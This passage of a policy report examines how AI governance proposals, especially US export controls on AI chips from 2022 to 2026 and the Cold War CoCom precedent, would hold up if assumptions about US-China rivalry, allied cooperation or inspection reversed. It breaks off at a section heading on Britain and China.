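# How AI governance proposals would fare if their geopolitical assumptions reversed

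## What the proposals assume and how a reversal tests them

Proposals for governing advanced AI set out how governments might limit, monitor or steer the development of the most capable AI systems. Some concern a single country. Others ask states to withhold a technology from a rival or to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, and these depend on assumptions about world politics that are not always stated. They may assume that the United States and China will stay rivals, or that Washington's allies will follow its lead. Either assumption could reverse, which would test how much of the proposal still works.

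Six designs dominate the discussion:

- Export controls on AI chips oblige a seller to obtain a government licence before shipping the chips to certain countries, above all China.
- Location verification would let a government or a manufacturer confirm where a chip is after its sale.
- An international AI agency would inspect data centres and developers in its member states, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
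- Joint work among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, would spare each country from doing all the testing alone.
- A US-China dialogue gives the two governments a regular channel for discussing AI risks and warning each other of incidents.
- An allied project would have the United States and chosen partners build the most advanced systems together and keep everyone else out.

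### Why so many designs start from chips

An AI chip performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training and running a large model both consist mostly of such arithmetic. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, the total quantity of these chips and its growth rate are a key factor in how much research the field can do and how many models it can train and deploy.

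Chips are also more practical to regulate than software, which crosses a border in seconds. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and install a chip, and very few companies can manufacture one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists three main components: logic dies that do the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed them data, and an advanced package that joins the two. Making the logic dies requires lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that ASML's *Our products* describes as unique to ASML.

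| Step | Main firms | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (Micron: United States) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. In 2025, the four American chip designers used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies, because phones and personal computers draw on the same factory lines. Memory and packaging are therefore narrower chokepoints, and a government that restricts them does less damage to other industries than one that restricts logic dies. Ownership of the finished chips has also become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google,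 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The US government has direct authority over the chip designers. For most of the other steps in chip production, it needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, or a legal way to bind their companies.

### Five premises

A premise is a condition in world politics that a proposal needs in order to work, whether or not its authors state it. Five of them recur:

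1. The rivalry between the United States and China lasts.
2. The United States and its allies act together.
3. The chip supply chain stays concentrated in their hands.
4. Governments keep a policy across elections.
5. Great powers accept inspection.

No proposal depends on all five assumptions. Export controls depend on the first four, while an international agency depends mostly on the fifth. Supporters of the two proposals make nearly opposite assumptions about how Washington and Beijing will behave.

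The first premise, that rivalry between the US and China lasts, looked safe for most of 2025. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes how the Trump administration's AI Action Plan moved federal policy away from a market-driven approach and towards state influence over the whole technology, primarily to win a race with China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China, which the trade publication Tom's Hardware called a complete U-turn. Chinese companies waited several more months before they could order any, and then only for specific institutions and applications. Rivalry can evidently coexist with trade and with the leaders' summits of 2026. The premise is therefore too loose to build a proposal on unless the designer specifies which part of the relationship has to stay hostile.

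On the second premise, the memory trade is a good example of the allies moving together. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion. New US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI. An American rule stopping a Korean company's sales is cooperation of a sort, though a company's compliance under legal pressure is weaker than its government's agreement. Some in Europe favor a different course. CERRE recommends that the EU copy neither the American nor the Chinese model and instead build a "credible countermodel" with the middle powers, meaning states such as the UK, Canada and Japan that have real economic or technical weight but cannot match the two leaders. No government has to take this advice, but it shows that serious people in Brussels already plan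 for an alliance shift.

The third premise could fail through Chinese engineering progress alone, without any political change. It still holds for the most advanced technology but is weakening below that level. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned Shanghai company has begun mass-producing deep ultraviolet machines, the generation below EUV, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase responded that a handful of tools is far from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, although one Chinese startup promises to commercialise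 its light source in three to five years. Chinese data centres are buying more domestic chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%, even though Tom's Hardware estimates that domestic data-centre chips are five to ten years behind.

The fourth assumption is weak, at least on the American side. CERRE finds that China's AI policy has been consistent since its 2017 development plan. It finds that US federal policy has changed significantly since 2025, while states such as California and New York legislate along the earlier lines. Elections are only part of the reason, since the H200 decision came in the middle of a presidential term and a further chip rule followed in November 2026.

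There is little evidence from AI itself on the fifth premise, because no treaty yet obliges a state to admit AI inspectors. Data centres that train commercial models can also do military work, so a government that opens them to inspectors gives away something of value and will want equal access to its rival's sites in return. The closest evidence comes from nuclear inspection.

### How to find a premise

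Authors seldom list their premises, so readers need a way to identify them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides one. It first defines an assumption as a condition that a proposal presumes to be true, and later as a condition that must be true for the proposal to be effective. These definitions can identify different assumptions, because an author may presume something the plan does not need or overlook something it does. The second definition is the useful one for world politics.

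The method breaks a proposal into its answers to four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. Comparing the answers reveals the proposal's assumptions, such as that the named actor can use the named tool ("who" and "how") and that the tool would achieve the aim ("how" and "why").

Export controls are a convenient test case. The aim is to keep China behind in advanced AI, the object is AI chips and the machines that make them, the actor is the US government, and the tool is the refusal of a licence. The aim already assumes the first premise. Whether the actor can use the tool depends on the second, because an American refusal stops sales of Dutch machines or Korean memory chips only if the Netherlands and South Korea cooperate. Whether the tool serves the aim depends on the third, because a refusal sets China back only if China cannot buy or build something as good.

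Narayanan and colleagues applied their questions to five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk, a framework from three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulating frontier AI, California's vetoed bill SB-1047, and a framework by four US senators. All five assumed that disclosures from companies about AI development are useful. Four assumed that government has the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards. The proposals agreed much less on which techniques reduce risk. None of the shared assumptions that Narayanan and colleagues list concerns the conduct of a foreign government. The sample explains this. As they acknowledge, the proposals' authors mostly live in the United States, so the proposals lack many international perspectives.

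They also set aside a fifth question, when to govern, saying that proposals rarely discuss the order of steps. This gap matters for studying reversals, because an inspection scheme has records and staff to fall back on only if it started work before the diplomatic break.

Their appendix adds that the assumptions depend on one another. The third premise partly rests on the second, because the supply chain is in "their" hands only while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands count as "they". A government might adopt several proposals at once as insurance, but if all of them need Dutch and Korean cooperation, they would all fail if that cooperation ended.

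*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that helps to decide which premises deserve the most worry. The team developed it at the research institute RAND for the US Army, which was trying to plan as much as 30 years ahead by extrapolating current trends. Trends are a poor guide to so uncertain a future, so the team started from the assumptions in existing plans instead. The method became useful to many more planners when the end of the Cold War made even the near future hard to predict. Under this method, an assumption is important if negating it would lead to significant changes in the plan.

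In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls these assumptions "load-bearing" and tells planners to look for the ones that are also vulnerable, meaning that future events could overturn them. His running example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest will be free is always load-bearing, but it is solid for a spouse's birthday and may be very vulnerable for a first date. Once planners find a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, they look for signposts, which are events that warn of its failure, such as a forecast of rain. They also plan shaping actions to help the assumption hold, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing their car.

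The method has uncovered an assumption much like the familiar one in AI policy that the United States will keep its lead in chips. In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a proposed military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the doctrine was changed to address the point openly.

Signposts are harder to use between rival states, which may try to mislead each other. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from deliberate deception. A Chinese EUV machine would be an obvious signpost for the third premise. But Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China's prototype announcements could be aimed partly at pressing the United States and its allies to ease their restrictions. Ahn also had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese lithography machine, announced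 a few years ago, being used in mass production. Mass production of chips with such a machine would be a better signpost than the announcement of a prototype.

### Three reversals and four tests

Planners define a hedging action by treating a plausible failure of an assumption as certain and then replanning. This report applies the same method to AI governance through three reversals of geopolitical assumptions, without predicting that any of them will happen.

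- **Renewed engagement:** the United States and China move from rivalry towards trade and cooperation on AI.
- **Breakdown of engagement:** states that had been cooperating turn hostile or leave an agreement.
- **Alliance shift:** the United States and its partners stop acting together, or partners align with someone else.

Renewed engagement removes the first premise, a breakdown removes the fifth, and an alliance shift removes the second and, with it, much of the third. The fourth has no separate reversal because a change of government policy is one way any of the three reversals can happen.

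After a reversal, four questions show what remains of a design:

- **Purpose:** is there still a reason for the measure?
- **Participation:** do the states and firms it needs still take part?
- **Enforcement:** can anyone still carry it out?
- **Recovery:** can it restart if politics turns back?

After a reversal, whether a measure is still needed and whether it can still work are separate questions. A measure may keep its members long after it has stopped serving a purpose, while another may still be well justified but have no inspectors who can get access.

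In an invented case, ten countries, including the United States, set up a chip register. Sellers report every sale of AI chips, and inspectors may count the chips in members' data centres. The only aim stated in the founding text is to stop resellers from passing chips to China. A seller that files false reports loses its American export licence. Two years later the United States makes peace with China, abolishes the licence requirement and lets anyone sell chips there.

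The register loses its purpose because there is no longer anything to smuggle. If the founders had given it a second aim, such as knowing where somebody could train a very large model, it would still be useful. Participation declines more slowly, as firms resent the paperwork and governments that joined to please Washington lose interest, though a few may continue out of habit. Enforcement fails at once, because the only penalty was the loss of a licence that nobody now needs.

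How well the register recovers from a pause in reporting depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast chip sales grow. Suppose that sales double every year, from 100,000 chips in the register's first year to 800,000 in its fourth, and that reporting stops after the second. If the rivalry returns at the end of year four, the register covers 300,000 chips out of 1.5 million, or 20%. Real chip sales have grown in much this way. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's stock would be less than two years old even if no chip ever wore out. If sales kept doubling, two more years of reporting would bring the register back to about 81% of all chips sold, but it still wouldn't show where the missing 1.2 million went. A simple safeguard would have been a separate law that kept sellers reporting whether or not they needed a licence.

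An alliance shift would weaken the same register in a different way. Its purpose would remain, but if three members left, their resellers would become the new route to China.

### What precedents can and cannot show

The hypothetical reversals can be compared with some real ones. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which they later dissolved. The United States tightened and later loosened its rules on commercial satellites. Nuclear inspectors have lost access to countries and sometimes regained it, and scientific cooperation has stopped and resumed as political relations changed.

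Such cases can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how likely it is. There are only a handful, and the selection is skewed because agreements that collapse in public attract more study than those that quietly continue. There is also no comparison case, since nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without CoCom. Dewar and colleagues concede that their own method has the same weakness, because watching a single plan over time proves nothing about its merits unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

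Nuclear and AI technologies also differ. Nuclear material is radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it, and governments supervise most of the places that handle it. AI chips are commercial goods that private firms sell in enormous numbers, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy it as a file. Precedents probably carry over best where the mechanism is political or commercial, such as how foreign customers respond to a supplier whose government keeps changing the rules. They carry over worst where speed matters. The four big American designers of AI chips spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors who return to a nuclear site after five years may find much of the plant unchanged. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, inspectors who returned after five years would have records for about 3% of it.

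## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Export controls have been in use the longest of the six designs, and US policy on them has reversed several times. Rivalry with China continued throughout, and the reversals came from within Washington, so they are mostly evidence about the fourth premise, that governments keep a policy. They also show how the Chinese government responds when the US loosens a control.

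### How a licence rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the licence rules and decides on applications. Its main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The main threshold since late 2023 has been 4,800. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so BIS has added bandwidth limits to some rules.

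The controls are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau the same way. The controls depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary, wherever it is.

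A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves, and BIS sets a review policy for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant has an exceptional reason, so few companies apply, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each sale on its merits. A change of review policy can therefore allow sales that were nearly banned, without changing the licence requirement.

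Many of these chips go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to their buyers without entering the United States. The US government claims jurisdiction over them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a factory whose main equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those that no American company designed. A Taiwanese or Korean firm that ignores the rule risks losing its American equipment, software and customers.

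### Nine changes in four years

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Broader thresholds catch chips redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets licences and quotas worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced |
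| April 2025 | H20 sales to China need a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales to China move to case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Tighter |

At first a chip needed a licence only if it combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 is half the threshold. The Bureau said in a press release that the 2023 rules were meant to restrict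 China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The December 2024 rules aimed more broadly to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted the world into three tiers. A JD Supra summary lists favoured destinations that include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, the four places whose cooperation matters most to chip production, but omit some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, and the middle tier was everyone else. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that each middle-tier country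 had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by giving the US certain government-to-government assurances. The rule also added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and promised a replacement, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US partners and allies had protested against the rule. Its text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still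 applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports, but BIS took a year to confirm this.

US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip reversed in about three months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay Washington 15% of the revenue from such sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking functions. American proposals such as the Chip Security Act had encouraged this suspicion. The regulators soon began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

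On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to another summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, is well below both limits.

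To ship chips to China, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's US shipments. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of each shipment. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips from Taiwan must go through the United States before they can go to China. This lets the US government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

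### The November 2026 rule

The latest change closed a gap that let Chinese companies rent H100s in third countries, even though they could not buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

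Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, counted at one data centre or across several that are networked to work as a unit. Perkins Coie's figures for the Diffusion Rule allow a conversion into chips:

- 790,000,000 TPP ÷ 50,000 chips = 15,800 TPP per chip, which matches the H100.
- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 760 chips.

For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A data centre can therefore rent Chinese customers a little over a third of that number without a licence. A customer could stay under the threshold by spreading work over several unconnected sites. This works much better for running a finished model than for training one, because chips must constantly exchange data during training.

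BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access deals, which may leave operators unsure whether they have already broken the law.

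Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass the chips on. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It keeps two parts, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

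The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes both the writing of the rule and the decision to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS usually writes its own rules. A foreign government trying to predict American policy therefore has to watch at least three offices, and BIS, the one with the experience, may not be in charge.

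### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

The first rules and the H200 decision rest on opposite ideas of what American chips do for Washington's position.

The case for refusing to sell AI chips to China starts from the fact that Chinese factories make far fewer advanced chips than Chinese companies want. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, cites an analysts' estimate that China would make about 390,000 H200-equivalent chips in 2026. It also cites a calculation by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 850,000 imported H200s would be enough to train models as good as the leading American ones of the time. On those figures, imports would have tripled China's supply for the year. Both numbers are second-hand, and the "H200-equivalent" measure does not account for differences in memory and software. Even if China made twice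 as many chips as estimated, the imports would still more than double its supply.

Trump defended selling AI chips to China by citing jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

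The best version of this argument is that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write their code for Nvidia's software, and moving that code to a Chinese chip takes time and reduces performance. Each H200 sold in China also takes an order away from a Chinese rival that needs revenue and customer feedback to improve. China would have more to lose from a future cut-off if it relied on American chips. On this view, the controls of 2022 and 2023 worked against US interests by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected home market.

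The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* disputes this. The think tank finds that H200s help Chinese firms make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, but that the sales do not appear to be slowing China's drive to build its own chips. It also finds that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips arrive. The argument also has an internal problem, because dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might stop the sales, and a buyer who saw the H20 go from legal to restricted and back within a season will prepare for a cutoff.

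### Why the H200s stopped in Hong Kong

The H200 decision tested whether Beijing would let its companies become dependent. For the most part, it would not.

Early in 2026, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington nevertheless approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Chinese customs was still blocking licensed chips in mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, which puts each buyer's limit at 75,000 chips.

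*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes limited deliveries in August and puts the American allowance higher, at up to 100,000 chips per company. Most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply the power to run the chips.

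By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so licensed chips stored there had already passed the American controls and lacked only Beijing's approval.

The H200s piled up because Beijing was rationing them, despite strong demand. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. It also cited a July report that total approvals might stay below 200,000 and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for running models. This policy lets companies use the American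 chip for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and keeps much of the remaining market for domestic suppliers.

If Introl's estimate of Chinese output is roughly right, the chips sitting idle in Hong Kong equal a year and a half of domestic production. Beijing's willingness to leave them there is strong evidence of how much it fears dependence on US chips. It doesn't refuse all of them, though. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

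The trade therefore needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments, so Washington cannot restart it alone. The Institute for Security and Technology anticipated this, noting that Beijing could approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips.

### China's other lever

China can also withhold exports. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. These materials go into chips, magnets and the motors of precision machines. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

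The largest step came in October 2025, when China announced rare-earth rules that covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material, in effect its own version of the US foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that suspended for a year both the October rules and a new US rule that had extended the American trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

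The truce matters for any plan that relies on export controls because the United States bargained away a security rule that had lasted about six weeks. China can also use minerals as leverage against US allies, since Dutch and Japanese equipment makers need rare-earth magnets as much as American firms do. This leverage weakens each time China uses it, because buyers look for other suppliers. American controls have weakened China's demand for foreign chips in the same way.

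### What a president can undo alone

Every change in the table came from the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS decide which products need a licence and on what terms, and it exempts these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments first. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the same Act to skip prior comment on the November rule. The government used less procedure for the H20 restriction, which it imposed simply by notifying Nvidia, and it effectively ended the Diffusion Rule with a press release.

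A president therefore doesn't need Congress to raise or lower a threshold, change a review policy, add or remove a country, or stop enforcing a rule, and the next president can undo any of these changes the same way.

Congress could make some of this permanent. A statute could require BIS to refuse licences for chips above a certain TPP, or bar any relaxation until Congress had voted on it. It could also settle whether renting out computing power counts as an export, since BIS has already changed its position on this and could change it back. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the Institute for Security and Technology discusses, would put the authority over remote access into law. Tighter controls have influential supporters in the House. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China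 Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China.

Even a strict statute would leave gaps. Officials would still choose how hard to pursue violators, and no American law can make China allow chip imports or make the Netherlands refuse to sell chipmaking machines. A statute would also slow later corrections, as happened with American satellites after Congress wrote tighter export rules into law in 1998.

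### If the United States and China reconcile

If the US and China renewed engagement, the controls would lose most of their purpose, because the US would no longer need to keep advanced chips from a country that had become a partner. Russia, Iran and North Korea would still be under embargo, but keeping chips from them would be harder once chips were plentiful in China, which trades with all three. The dependence argument would also be much weaker, since it is based mainly on the leverage that Chinese reliance gives the US over a rival.

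In a thaw, American chip firms would be glad to sell and Chinese firms would be glad to buy, but the H200 episode suggests that Beijing would keep protecting its chipmakers, at least until it trusted Washington not to change its policy again. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment largely at Washington's urging and would have little reason to keep them.

The government would still have the legal power to enforce export controls, since the 2018 Act does not depend on relations with China. But it could lose information. Applicants for H200 licences must list remote users from China and certain other countries, and the government would no longer receive these lists if it abolished the licence requirement, just as reports to the hypothetical chip register in the previous section stopped.

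BIS could restore a presumption of denial in a day, but it could not recover chips already exported. Suppose that China imported 850,000 H200s a year for two years while its own output stayed at 390,000 chips a year. It would then have about 2.5 million new chips, compared with 780,000 without the imports. A restored ban would stop further shipments but leave the 1.7 million imported chips in China. Those chips would become less important as newer ones came out, but this would take years.

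Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours. The customer keeps any model it has already trained but loses the computing power to train the next one. The January 2026 rule, however, gave case-by-case review to H200s bound for Shanghai and kept a presumption of denial for the same chips bound for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. A government that expected relations to worsen again would have done better to favour Singapore, and better still to let an American or Singaporean company own the data centre and rent it out.

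### If the allies stop cooperating

If US alliances shifted, the controls would serve the same purpose but be harder to enforce. Whether the United States could enforce them without help from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea depends on the product.

The United States could probably keep restricting exports of finished AI chips for some years. American companies design nearly all the best ones and must obey American law wherever TSMC makes the chips. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers and depends on American equipment, so it would have strong reasons to comply even if Taiwan's government objected.

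Controls on memory chips would be harder to enforce if South Korea became hostile. Samsung's lost sales in China show that the foreign direct product rule can work on a reluctant company, but South Korea was then an ally and chose not to resist. A hostile Korean government could order its firms to ignore the rule. To enforce it, the US would then have to punish the companies that supply most of the memory for Nvidia's chips.

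Allied governments matter most in controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its licence list in July 2023. The Netherlands began licensing ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines that September and has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over equipment made abroad but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which the Bureau trusted to run their own controls. Washington could cancel the exemption, and it would have some leverage, because ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in California. But the EU has a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and it could extend that law to chips. ASML would then have to break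 either American or European law. The United States could disrupt ASML's production, but that would also cut off the supply of machines used to make American chips.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments, because American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Malaysia or read Singapore's customs records without the host government's consent. The November 2026 rule seeks this cooperation by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Such threats work on a government that wants American chips and has no other supplier, but they work less well if Huawei can offer even a mediocre substitute. Washington has tried to close off that alternative too. In May 2025, as Engadget reported, BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls,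 but a country that had realigned with China would disregard it.

The exemption for US-based companies adds to the risk. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia after filing reports, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. This resembles the ranking of countries that made the Diffusion Rule unpopular with partners. It also gives a middle power that feels second-class a practical reason to look for other suppliers.

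Recovery after an alliance shift would also be harder than after a thaw with China, because AI chips are outdated within a few years while lithography machines can work for decades. Every machine that reached China during the rift would still be making chips after the allies reconciled.

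## Earlier Western export controls: CoCom and commercial satellites

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) operated from 1950 to 1994, through both a thaw with China and the collapse of the Soviet Union. American controls on commercial satellites are a useful second case because the United States tightened them in 1999 without its allies.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and six West European countries started CoCom in January 1950. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), describes CoCom as an informal body not based on a treaty. Its delegates met in Paris, largely in secret, and kept three lists of controlled goods: weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" products, meaning civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines.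 Each member wrote the lists into its own rules and issued its own licences. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country needed an exception, which every member had to approve.

CoCom decisions required unanimity, so each government could veto the others' sales. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and turned down 31, or about 3%. The United States objected to 30 of the 31. The refusal rate probably understates the power of the veto, since firms had little reason to file a request that the United States was sure to block. Governments also settled some difficult cases privately, outside the committee.

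American aid helped persuade the allies at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was about $6.3 billion, compared with $1.8 billion in trade between Western and Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and that trade had grown to $2.5 billion. CoCom lasted almost 40 more years, so aid cannot have been the only reason it survived. German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they considered CoCom useful despite their many complaints, because they too wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. German officials also thought it would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organisation, since some governments would not publicly admit they belonged to it.

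### Britain's break over China

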